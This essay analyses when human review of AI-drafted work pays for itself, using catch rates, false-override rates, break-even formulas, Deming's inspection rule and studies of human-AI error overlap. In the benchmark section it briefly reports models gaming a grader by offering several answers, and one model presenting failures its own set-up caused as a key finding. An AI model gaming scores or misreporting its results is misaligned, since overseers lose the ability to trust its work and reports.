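# The expected net value of human review as AI error rates fall

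## What reviewing AI work involves and how its outcomes are counted

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. For example, doctors check suggested diagnoses, and border officers check automated face matches. Review can prevent errors, but it takes professionals' time, and they occasionally change something that was right. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, reviewers have fewer to find, so it is no longer obvious that every review is worth the time it takes and the errors it may introduce.

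Suppose a lawyer's client bought a faulty machine and wants to know how long it has to sue the supplier. An AI system drafts a memo with the deadline and the statutes and court decisions behind it, and the lawyer reads the memo before sending it. If the deadline is wrong, the lawyer may correct it, or may miss the mistake, in which case the client relies on a date that falls after its claim has lapsed. If the deadline is right, the lawyer usually leaves it alone. But a lawyer who remembers an older version of the statute may replace the right date with a wrong one, which leaves the client worse off than if nobody had reviewed the memo.

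A review has four possible outcomes: a wrong output corrected, a wrong output passed, a correct output passed, and a correct output spoiled. To see how they add up, using invented numbers, suppose a firm produces 1,000 such memos.

| | Lawyer changes the memo | Lawyer leaves the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong memos | 60 corrected | 40 passed |
| 900 correct memos | 18 spoiled | 882 passed |

Before review 100 memos were wrong. Afterwards 58 are: the 40 that the lawyers missed and the 18 that they spoiled.

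### The terms and their symbols

The *AI error rate* (e) is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review, here 10%. The *catch rate* (c) is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects, here 60%. The *false override rate* (f) is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse, here 18 in 900, or 2%. Because f applies to the correct memos, which far outnumber the wrong ones when the AI is mostly right, the reviewer can spoil many memos even if f is far smaller than c.

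An *escaped error* is an AI error that gets past the reviewer and into use. A lawyer who suspects the date is wrong but replaces it with another wrong date has not caught the error, because c counts only corrections. Rewriting a clumsy sentence without changing the advice is not a false override, because it doesn't make the work worse.

The error rate e also depends on the unit being counted. If a memo relies on twenty authorities, and the AI gets each one wrong 1% of the time independently of the others, the chance that the memo contains at least one wrong authority is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. So e is 1% per authority or about 18% per memo, and either figure works as long as c, f and the costs refer to the same unit. Published scores use both sorts of unit, which is one reason they differ so much.

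The remaining symbols are costs. The *loss per error* (L) is the cost of one escaped error minus the cost of repairing it in review. If a missed deadline costs $50,000 and correcting the date would have taken $200 of the lawyer's time, L is $49,800. The *harm per false override* (H) is the cost of a reviewer replacing a correct output with a worse one. In the deadline example, H is probably close to L, since a wrong date does the same damage whoever wrote it. In medicine the two can differ greatly, since a doctor who overrides a correct all-clear may only order an unnecessary scan, while a missed tumour can kill. The *review cost* (k) is the time, pay and delay that go into one review, whether or not it finds anything, so the firm above incurs it 1,000 times to get 60 corrections.

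The *net value of review* is the expected losses prevented, minus the expected harm from false overrides, minus the review cost. The *break-even error rate* is the AI error rate at which a given review has zero net value. In *selective review*, a firm checks only some memos, chosen by risk or at random. It incurs k less often, but every error in an unread memo escapes.

### Review, advice and joint drafting

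Review starts from a finished output. If the lawyer didn't review the memo, it would go out as the AI wrote it, so the right comparison is between the reviewed memo and the unchecked one.

Advice differs from review in that the lawyer works out the deadline and asks the AI for a view before settling on an answer. The lawyer would have an answer even without the AI, so studies of advice usually compare people who have AI advice with people who don't. A finding that doctors do better with AI advice than without it doesn't show whether they do better than the AI alone, which is the comparison needed to value review. The order of events may also change how people behave. Someone who has already reached a conclusion can compare the AI's answer with it, whereas a reviewer who begins with a polished memo may never form an independent view.

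In joint drafting, the lawyer writes an outline, the AI fills it in, the lawyer asks for changes and the AI redrafts. The AI never produces a complete output that no human has shaped, so e, c and f are not well defined. One can still measure the quality of the final memo and the hours it took, but one cannot count how many AI errors the lawyer caught. In practice, review and joint drafting overlap, since a reviewer who sends a memo back to the AI with questions has begun to draft jointly.

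### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

A natural argument against review is that once the AI is more accurate than the professional, the professional can only make things worse. Results that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 look like good evidence for this. Their system, MAI-DxO, diagnoses patients step by step, as doctors do (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026), by simulating a panel of clinical experts (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). The AI and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36% (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*,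 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These figures are totals, but a physician reviews one case at a time. The AI gets 17 of 100 hard cases wrong, and we can't tell from the published averages how many of those 17 a physician would have got right. The physician's 36 correct answers might all fall among the 83 cases the AI also got right, in which case the physician's own diagnosis would not help with the other 17. Or the 36 might include all 17 cases the AI missed, and a physician who stepped in only on those would bring the total to 100. In either case, a physician who replaced every AI diagnosis with their own would bring the total down to 36.

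*Error overlap* is the extent to which the AI and the reviewer make mistakes on the same cases. When overlap is low, the reviewer could catch more of the AI's errors. But even a full list of which cases each gets right would not determine the catch rate, c, because checking an answer is a different task from producing one. Checking can be easier. A lawyer who would never have found the governing statute can open it once the memo has named it, and see that the period is three years rather than the four stated in the memo. Checking can also lead to a worse result than working alone. A lawyer who would have reached the right date unaided may accept the wrong one from a confidently worded memo. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Researchers therefore cannot calculate c from two accuracy scores and have to measure it by watching people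 review.

The scores also depend on the conditions of the test. In Microsoft's 2025 version, which used 304 cases from the same journal, the AI got 85% right and a panel of 21 American and British doctors got 19.9%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that those doctors had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to consult, all of which a doctor reviewing AI output in a hospital would normally have. In the 2026 round, physicians with reference materials scored 36%. The materials probably explain part of the difference, though the two rounds may differ in other ways.

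In the Microsoft study, an error is a failure to name the expected diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis that a follow-up visit would have corrected counts the same as a fatal one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would have happened to patients, and that a hospital study is planned. The study therefore estimates e, at 17% and 20% on its two sets of cases, but not L.

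### How far error rates vary by task

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the data company Mercor, covers work more like the lawyer's memo. Professionals from law firms, banks and consultancies wrote the tasks, which an AI agent carries out using project files, email and spreadsheets. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* lists 240 tasks, 80 each in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, with 955 pass-or-fail criteria, or about four per task. Under the stricter of the benchmark's two measures, an agent passes a task only if its output meets every criterion on a single attempt.

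Early in 2026 the best model passed 24% of an earlier and larger set of tasks. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that the best score on 8 September was 68.6%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Part of that rise comes from changes to the test. They revised the tasks so that each has one correct answer that the agent can find in the files, and the clearer tasks raised scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a later ranking that includes newer models, lists a best score of 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. In November the best scores on Mercor's leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, were 76.7% in law, 86.9% in banking and 95.3% in consulting. If these are whole-task passes, as the 68.6% was, e is about 23% in law, 13% in banking and 5% in consulting. If they are average shares of criteria met, the share of outputs with an error is at least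 as high and probably higher. A different version of Google's Gemini 4 leads in each of the three jobs, so a firm using one model for all three would see somewhat higher error rates. Mercor lists a best score of 61.8% on a separate accounting benchmark.

What counts as an error on APEX-Agents has changed. In July, Mercor's researchers found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers where the files supported only one. The old grader checked only whether the right information was present, so an agent that offered two deadlines got credit if either was correct. The new grader gives such an answer zero, which is closer to how a client would judge it. The grader is an AI model, and Bennett and colleagues put its false negative rate at 8.0%, so some of the measured errors are probably correct work.

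When each task was run four times, the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed all four attempts on only 56.3% of tasks. A lawyer who saw the AI handle a question well last week therefore has less reason than one might think to trust it on the same question today.

A memo that meets every criterion in a rubric can still contain mistakes that no criterion covers. One example is *fabricated content*, which is something an AI states that has no source, such as a court case that does not exist. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a legal benchmark of 120 tasks in 24 practice areas. Its grading applies a rubric and also checks every deliverable against the source documents for fabricated content.

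Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The standard was whether Epoch would accept the work from an employee. In the October round the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that if a human had handed in this work, Epoch would have rejected it or had it revised in every case. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November, and again none met the employee standard. The October leaders therefore had an error rate of about 35% when counted by rubric item and 100%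 when counted by finished piece of work. At that rate the output clearly needs checking, and the open question is whether repairing it takes less time than doing the job from scratch.

A hurried reader could easily miss some of the errors. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures, which its own set-up had caused, as a key finding about what the models could do. This fits the view in Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness of the newest models "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and has become harder to describe.

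Epoch has dropped one task from the set, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one in a single try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks as AI masters them keeps the error rate on the remaining ones high, so Epoch's scores are a poor guide to routine work, where a firm would first consider skipping review.

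## The net value of a review and the error rate at which it reaches zero

A review is worth the average cost of a memo that nobody reads minus the average cost of a memo that a lawyer reads. An unread memo is wrong with probability e. If it goes out wrong, it costs L plus the repair cost r, which L does not include. An unread memo therefore costs e·(L + r) on average.

When a lawyer reads the memo, there are four costs to add up:

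- e·(1 − c)·(L + r), for wrong memos that the lawyer misses
- e·c·r, for wrong memos that the lawyer repairs
- (1 − e)·f·H, for correct memos that the lawyer spoils
- k, for the reading itself

Subtracting these four from e·(L + r) leaves:

Net value of review = e·c·L − (1 − e)·f·H − k

A caught error costs r and an escaped one costs L + r, so the repair cost cancels out and each catch saves L. The product of e and c is the share of all memos in which the lawyer corrected an error.

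Collecting the terms in e turns the formula into e·(c·L + f·H) − (k + f·H), which is a straight line in e. It crosses zero at the break-even error rate:

Break-even error rate = (k + f·H) / (c·L + f·H)

The numerator is the average cost of a review when the memo is right. The denominator is how much more a review is worth on a wrong memo than on a right one. If k is larger than c·L, the break-even rate is above 100%, and review loses money on average even when every memo is wrong. This would happen if a lawyer charged $150 to look for mistakes that cost $100 each.

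### A worked example

In this invented example, an escaped error in a firm's memos costs $20,000 on average. A lawyer spends half an hour on each memo at $300 an hour, so k is $150. The lawyers catch 70% of wrong memos and spoil 2% of correct ones. A spoiled memo costs only $1,000, because these lawyers mostly err towards caution. For example, they might replace the right deadline with one that is too early, so the client rushes to file but keeps its claim.

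With these values, c·L is $14,000 and f·H is $20, so the net value of a review is 14,020e − 170 dollars. It reaches zero when e is 170/14,020, or about 1.2%. The sums per 1,000 memos are as follows.

| AI error rate | Losses prevented | Harm from false overrides | Cost of reviewing | Net value | Net value per memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,400,000 | $18,000 | $150,000 | $1,232,000 | $1,232 |
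| 1% | $140,000 | $19,800 | $150,000 | −$29,800 | −$30 |
| 0.1% | $14,000 | $19,980 | $150,000 | −$155,980 | −$156 |

The losses prevented shrink tenfold from one row to the next, while the other two amounts barely change. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the net value of a review approaches −(k + f·H), here −$170 per memo, because the lawyer still spends half an hour on each memo and still spoils one in fifty.

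Each percentage-point drop in the AI error rate, e, lowers the net value of a review by about $140, whatever the starting rate. The value falls by $1,232 as e goes from 10% to break-even, and by another $170 as e goes from there to zero. Skipping review therefore forgoes $1,232 a memo when the AI errs 10% of the time, far more than the $170 wasted by reviewing a perfect AI.

The firm is better off with the more accurate AI, even though reviewing that AI's memos has a negative net value. Leaving aside repairs, a reviewed memo costs $768 on average when e is 10%. When e is 1%, a reviewed memo costs $230 and an unread one $200, so the firm saves $538 per memo if it keeps reviewing and $568 if it stops.

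The lowest error rate in law on APEX-Agents is about 23%, roughly nineteen times the break-even rate in this example. That is a strong reason to review such work, though some of those failures may reflect missing a single criterion rather than making a $20,000 mistake.

### Which terms matter most

The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time while holding the others fixed. Inputs that always appear multiplied together, such as c and L, share a row when changing either one has the same effect.

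| Change | Break-even error rate | Net value at e = 10% | Net value at e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2% | $1,232 | −$30 |
| c halved to 35%, or L halved to $10,000 | 2.4% | $532 | −$100 |
| c raised to 100% | 0.8% | $1,832 | $30 |
| L doubled to $40,000 | 0.6% | $2,632 | $110 |
| k halved to $75 | 0.7% | $1,307 | $45 |
| k doubled to $300 | 2.3% | $1,082 | −$180 |
| f halved to 1%, or H halved to $500 | 1.1% | $1,241 | −$20 |
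| f doubled to 4%, or H doubled to $2,000 | 1.4% | $1,214 | −$50 |
| H raised to $20,000 | 3.8% | $890 | −$406 |

When the AI errs often, the catch rate and the loss per error affect the value of a review much more than the review cost does. At e = 10%, halving either one lowers the value by $700, while halving the review cost raises it by only $75. Halving e to 5% has almost exactly the same effect as halving c, because the amount the lawyer saves depends on the product of e, c and L.

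When e is 1%, a review produces a small net loss. Halving the review cost, doubling L, or having a lawyer who never misses an error would each turn that loss into a gain. A firm usually can't choose its L, and no lawyer catches every error, so cutting the cost by making reviews quicker is probably the most practical option.

False overrides have little effect in most of the table only because the example assumes that each one does little harm. In the last row, a spoiled memo does as much damage as an escaped error, as it would if the lawyer's wrong deadline were too late rather than too early. The expected harm from false overrides is then close to $400 per review, well over twice the cost of the lawyer's time, and the break-even error rate triples.

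The catch rate is the share of errors a reviewer notices multiplied by the share of those they fix properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) separates the two steps in a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, where the roles are partly reversed because an AI flags likely payment errors and staff correct them. The simulation starts with the AI flagging 80% of the errors it could detect and staff correcting 80% of the real errors it flags. If either rate drops to 60% while the other stays at 80%, 48% of the detectable errors are corrected and 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target by reviewing AI flags alone. A failed correction still uses staff time.

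### When only accuracy counts

Many comparisons of people and AI count right and wrong answers and ignore everything else. In the formula this means setting k to zero and making H equal to L, so that a spoiled answer is exactly as bad as an escaped error. Review then helps only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

If e is 5%, 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors corrects 40 of them. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer must spoil fewer than 40 of the 950 correct outputs, so f has to stay below about 4.2%. If e is 1%, the same reviewer corrects 8 outputs and must spoil fewer than 8 of 990, so f has to stay below about 0.8%. With an f of 2%, the review would leave 21 fewer errors per 1,000 outputs when e is 5%, but about 12 more when e is 1%.

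The catch rate has to be at least 19 times the false override rate when e is 5%, 99 times when e is 1%, and 999 times when e is 0.1%. A reviewer whose two rates stay the same as the AI improves will eventually fall short of the required ratio, unless their false override rate is zero.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the probability GPT-4o gave for each. Because there were only two possible answers, overruling a wrong AI always fixed an error and overruling a correct one always created an error, so accuracy alone shows whether e·c exceeds (1 − e)·f. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its prediction were less accurate than the AI alone, which means (1 − e)·f was larger. When it was unsure, they improved accuracy, and the best policy was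 to accept the AI's confident answers and give the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of switching to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy still sent some statements to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

The participants had no professional training in fact-checking, and a specialist might have a better c and f. The experiment also gave every mistake the same weight. When mistakes differ in cost, a review can lower accuracy and still be worth paying for. In the memo example with e at 2%, 20 of 1,000 memos are wrong before review. The lawyers correct 14 of them but add errors to about 20 correct memos, which leaves nearly 26 wrong. Each review still gains $110, because the errors the lawyers remove cost twenty times as much as the ones they add.

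A firm that treats all errors alike but still counts the reviewer's time can use a condition published for financial documents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) covers software that reads amounts and dates off invoices and bank statements. Review pays if the chance that a figure is right before review is less than 1 minus the chance that it is wrong after review, minus the ratio of review cost to loss. The chance that a figure is wrong after review, because the reviewer either missed an error or introduced one, is e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·f. Substituting this into the condition gives the net value formula with H equal to L.

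Lonkar's version is convenient because a firm can measure the error rate after review by auditing reviewed documents, without separating misses from false overrides. But it can mislead a firm whose AI is improving, because the error rate after review falls as e falls. Suppose H is $20,000 and the other numbers match the memo example. When e is 10%, 4.8% of memos are still wrong after review. A firm that kept using 4.8% after its AI improved would stop reviewing once e fell below about 5.6%, even though review is worth its cost until e falls to 3.8%.

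### How many of the reviewer's corrections are right

A manager who looks through the lawyers' changes will find repaired errors mixed with spoiled memos. Leaving out changes that made no difference, the share of corrections that are right is

e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·f)

In the memo example, reviewing 1,000 memos at e = 10% yields 70 right corrections and 18 wrong ones, so about 80% of the corrections are right. At e = 1%, there are 7 right corrections and about 20 wrong ones, so 26% are right. At e = 0.1%, 3% are right. The lawyers are equally skilled in all three cases, with the same c and f. Similarly, when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, most positive results are false alarms.

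The number of changes is a poor guide to whether review is catching errors. The lawyers make 88 consequential changes per 1,000 memos at e = 10%, 27 at e = 1% and 21 at e = 0.1%. From e = 1% to e = 0.1%, the AI's errors fall by 90%, but the changes fall by less than a quarter. Nearly all of the 21 changes at e = 0.1% are mistakes, but a manager who saw only the count might reasonably conclude that the review was worth its cost. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI risk estimates, recommends counting reviewers' overrides and also comparing them with what later turns out to be true.

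A review can be worthwhile even if a low share of its corrections are right. At the break-even error rate of 1.2%, only about 30% of the lawyers' corrections are right. Each right correction saves $20,000 and each wrong one costs $1,000, so if the lawyers' time were free, one right correction would offset twenty wrong ones, and the review would be worthwhile if more than 1 in 21 corrections (4.8%) were right.

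With k set to zero, the break-even rate is 0.14%, so at e = 0.1% the lawyers would do net harm even if they worked for free. Faster or cheaper reading can lower the break-even rate from 1.2% to 0.14%. To go lower, the firm would need lawyers who spoil fewer memos, do less damage when they spoil one, or catch more errors.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers compared error rates with ratios of costs long before anyone did so for AI. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1989) considers a manufacturer that buys parts, some defective, and can either test each one on arrival or send them all straight to the assembly line. Testing costs k₁ per part. If a defective part gets onto the line, the finished product fails its final test, and taking it apart, repairing it and testing it again costs k₂. The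 manufacturer has to replace the defective part either way, so the replacement cost cancels, as r did above.

If a share p of the parts is defective, testing saves an average of p·k₂ per part and costs k₁. The manufacturer should test every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂ and none if it is smaller. When every part has the same chance of being defective, testing half of them is never the cheapest choice, because if testing one part saves money on average, so does testing each of the others.

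SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a card game that teaches the rule. Players deal fifteen cards and treat clubs as defective, so p is 25%. One group pays $1 to inspect a card and $10 for each club that gets through, so its break-even rate is 10%. It will spend about $20 if it inspects every card and about $42 if it inspects none. The other group pays $2 and $5, so its break-even rate is 40%, and it will spend about $40 with inspection and $29 without. The first group should therefore inspect every card and the second should inspect none, even though both face the same defect rate.

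Deming's own example is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. Only one or two circuits in 10,000 were defective. A test cost 30 cents and replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. The maker was losing almost 30 cents on each circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, which was nearly a tenth of the cost of making the set. The engineer in charge had ordered the tests because the supplier lacked the equipment to run such strict ones, and apparently no one had considered that the supplier's circuits might be good enough without them.

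For AI review, Deming's ratio is k/L. The break-even formula reduces to this ratio when the inspector finds every defect (c is 100%) and never rejects a good part (f is zero). In the memo example, k/L is 0.75%. Allowing for the 30% of errors that the lawyers miss raises the break-even error rate to 1.07%, and also allowing for the memos they spoil raises it to 1.2%. A firm that used Deming's ratio would therefore keep reviewing at error rates between 0.75% and 1.2%, where the net value of review is negative.

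The omission matters more in an example that Deming took from William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. The ratio of the two costs is 1 in 2,000, so Deming concludes that the bank should check everything. He adds that a checker may find only half the errors, or two in three at best. If the checker finds half, the break-even rate doubles to 1 in 1,000. At exactly that error rate, the bank gains nothing from checking if the checker finds half the errors, and about 8 cents per transaction if the checker finds two in three. If the checker also spoils one correct transaction in 5,000, at the same $500 each, that costs 10 cents per transaction, and the bank is better off not checking.

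Deming knew that tests pass some bad parts and reject some good ones. Elsewhere in the chapter he proposes running a cheap test and a more reliable one on the same 200 parts, then adding the cost of each error to the cost of the cheap test. His break-even ratio leaves out both kinds of error. This omission may not matter much in a factory, because a machine that measures a circuit can be far more reliable than a person reading a page of figures.

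Another difference is that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, so a defect missed at inspection leads to a repair of known cost. Nobody tests a legal memo again after the lawyer has approved it, and the error may be discovered only in court. Deming notes that once a defective product reaches a customer, the repair is a small part of the cost, and most of the rest is lost business, which he considers impossible to estimate. For AI-drafted work, L, the cost of a missed error, is nearly always this hard to estimate, so it makes sense to try several values of L in the formula.

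Kovrr describes a test in circulation for AI oversight that, like Deming's ratio, compares the cost of review with the error rate times the cost of an uncaught error. Kovrr makes the same two corrections to it, for errors that the reviewer misses and for correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Kovrr does not name anyone who relies on the uncorrected test. A formula for bank fraud in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) makes only the first correction. It values a switch from reviewing every payment to automating some of them, and counts missed fraud against automation only if a human reviewer would have caught it. It has no term for legitimate payments that human reviewers block by mistake, so it may make human review look somewhat better than it is.

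AI reviewers can also follow the all-or-none rule, at least when they are told how long a lookup takes and how much time an escaped error wastes. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine financial figures. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and the break-even rate was 27/600, or 4.5%. Lijo also told it how often the drafts were wrong. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, close to break-even, it looked up every figure about half the time. From 10% upwards, it always looked up every figure. The experiment shows that the model can do the calculation and act on the result when it is given the numbers, though human reviewers rarely know any of them.

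Even there, all or nothing was not quite the best policy. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, and at an error rate of 2% one lookup would have been slightly cheaper on average than either nine or none. Deming's parts are tested either fully or not at all, but a person can also skim a memo. Suppose the lawyer in the memo example could skim in ten minutes, for $50, and would catch 40% of errors while still spoiling 2% of correct memos. The skim would break even at an error rate of about 0.9%. A full review is better when the error rate is above about 1.7%, a skim is better between 0.9% and 1.7%, and below 0.9% the firm should send the memo unread. Because each kind of review has its own break-even rate, a firm whose usual review is no longer worth its cost should try a lighter one before giving up review.

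### What the formula assumes

The formula treats c and f as fixed properties of the reviewer, an assumption industrial researchers have long questioned. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) contrasts an inspector whose error rates stay constant with one whose error rates shift as the share of defective items changes, and allows for anything in between. If reviewers of AI work catch a smaller share of errors when errors become rare, the value of review falls faster than the straight line implies. If the lawyers' catch rate had dropped to 35% by the time e reached 1%, each review would lose $100 rather than $30.

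The formula also assigns the same loss to every error. An average loss of $20,000 could come from errors that each cost about that much, or from many trivial errors and an occasional very costly one. These cases need to be treated differently if reviewers are better at catching either small or large errors.

Finally, the formula treats e as known and stable. Deming required the same of the defect rate. Emmanuel Papadakis, a quality engineer who applied Deming's rule to several manufacturing processes, stresses that it holds only under continuous monitoring, with no batches arriving from a process that has gone out of control. In several of his cases, the process never became reliable enough for the manufacturer to stop testing everything. An AI system's error rate can similarly change when its developer updates the model or clients start asking a new kind of question. A firm can learn e only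 by checking outputs. By the standard calculation that Lijo applies to AI drafts, the firm in the memo example would need to find no errors in about 246 randomly chosen memos to be 95% confident that e was below its break-even rate.

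## How a reviewer less accurate than the AI can still help

A reviewer can improve an AI's work without being more accurate than the AI. The reviewer needs to be right on some of the cases the AI gets wrong, and to leave nearly all of its correct answers alone. Whether a person can do both depends on how much their errors overlap with the AI's, and on whether they have a way to tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

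### Two judges and 10,000 cases

Suppose an AI and a reviewer each answer the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a contract allows early termination. The AI gets 9,500 right and the reviewer, working alone, gets 8,500 right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the reviewer is right 85% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
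|---|---|---|
| AI right | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| AI wrong | 425 | 75 |

The AI and the reviewer disagree on 1,850 of the 10,000 cases. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and the reviewer is right in 425, or 23%. Always siding with the reviewer gives an accuracy of 85%, and always siding with the AI gives 95%. But a reviewer who could tell when to override the AI would correct all 425 of those errors, raising accuracy to 99.25% and leaving only the 75 cases that both got wrong.

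A real reviewer will also press some disagreements in which they are wrong. A reviewer who presses 80% of the disagreements in which they are right provides a net benefit only if they press fewer than about 24% of those in which they are wrong.

If the AI's accuracy rises to 99% and the reviewer's stays the same, the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and the reviewer is right on 85 of them. But the reviewer is wrong on 1,485 cases that the AI gets right, so they are right in only about 5% of disagreements. If they insist on their answer in 80% of the disagreements where they are right, they must do so in fewer than 5% of the others to correct more errors than they introduce.

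The reviewer's errors may not be independent of the AI's. The next table keeps the reviewer's accuracy at 85% and varies how many of the AI's errors the reviewer would also make.

| AI accuracy | AI errors the reviewer shares | Disagreements | Share in which the reviewer is right | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None of 500 | 2,000 | 25% | 100% |
| 95% | 75 of 500 (independent) | 1,850 | 23% | 99.25% |
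| 95% | 250 of 500 | 1,500 | 17% | 97.5% |
| 95% | All 500 | 1,000 | 0% | 95% |
| 99% | 15 of 100 (independent) | 1,570 | 5% | 99.85% |

If the reviewer makes all 500 of the AI's errors too, they can't catch any of them by their own judgement. They are also wrong all 1,000 times they disagree with the AI.

The argument for using a reviewer less accurate than the AI must assume that the reviewer's errors differ from the AI's and that the reviewer has some sign of when they are likely to be right in a disagreement.

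A reviewer's own confidence may indicate when to overrule the AI. Suppose a reviewer is 85% accurate overall, but feels sure on half the cases and is right on 98% of those and 72% of the rest. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's and the reviewer overrules a 95% accurate AI only when sure, then in 10,000 cases they fix 245 errors and add 95, which raises accuracy from 95% to 96.5%. With a 99% accurate AI, the same policy fixes 49 errors and adds 99, which lowers accuracy to 98.5%.

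If errors are independent and there are two possible answers, overruling the AI improves accuracy only on cases where the reviewer is more accurate than the AI. Suppose the reviewer is right on a share *a* of some group of cases and the AI on a share *b*. The reviewer alone is right on a·(1 − b) of them and the AI alone on b·(1 − a), and the reviewer's share is larger only when *a* exceeds *b*. A reviewer who scores 85% overall can therefore still help a more accurate AI if they can pick out cases on which they do better. As the AI improves, there are fewer such cases.

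A lawyer can often settle a disagreement by reading the statute, so the premises matter most in work with nothing to look up, such as comparing two faces.

### How far people and models make the same mistakes

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much the errors of people and image-recognition networks overlapped on blurred and distorted photographs. They had 145 people and five networks sort 4,800 images into 16 categories, such as bear, oven or boat. For some images, all six people who saw the image were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right. For others, at least four of the networks were right and at most one person was.

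They then estimated how closely two judges' confidence in each label moved together, after accounting for the true label. A value of 0 means the judges' confidence levels are independent, and 1 means they move in step. The value was about 0.7 for pairs of people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for pairs of networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. A person was therefore a more independent check on a network than another network was.

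Steyvers and colleagues asked when a person and a network together would beat both two people and two networks, a comparison that matters to any firm that could have a second AI do the checking. The mixed pair won only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Their theory predicts that if the correlation between the person and the network were zero, the mixed pair could win with a larger gap in accuracy, but there would still be a limit.

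Those networks are far older and simpler than today's language models, which learn from what people write and so might share more of people's mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the errors of people with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two forecasting tasks. The correlation was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Part of the 0.96 may come from surprises no one could have foreseen, which make every forecast wrong in the same direction. The two correlations differ so much that a firm can't assume any particular overlap between human and AI errors in its own work.

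Asking the models to think differently from people helped little. Byun and Wilder's prompts included instructions to take a contrarian view and to correct for likely human mistakes. The correlation turned negative only once, when the models took a contrarian view of the social science experiments. In that case, combining the model and human forecasts gave a slight gain over the human forecasts alone.

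Their theory explains why shared errors are such an obstacle when people don't know how good the AI is. Suppose a person wants a rule for using an AI's forecasts that will beat their own forecasts however good the AI turns out to be, above some minimum. If the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, such a rule always exists. If they are positively correlated, it exists only when

shared error < (minimum link between the AI's forecasts and the truth) × (share of noise in the person's forecasts)

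Here the shared error is the covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and the link is the covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. This describes advice, because the benchmark is the person working alone. Swapping the roles of the person and the AI gives the equivalent for review, where a firm knows its AI well but is unsure how good its reviewers are. The last term then becomes the share of noise in the AI's forecasts. As that share approaches zero, so does the maximum shared error at which review is guaranteed to help.

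### Knowing which disagreements to press

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, built on the work of Steyvers and colleagues and tested both premises using 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was genuine, and GPT-4 had altered the results in the other. 171 neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, an older language model from Meta, tried to pick the genuine one. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but the two groups found different pairs difficult, and both were right more often when they were more confident.

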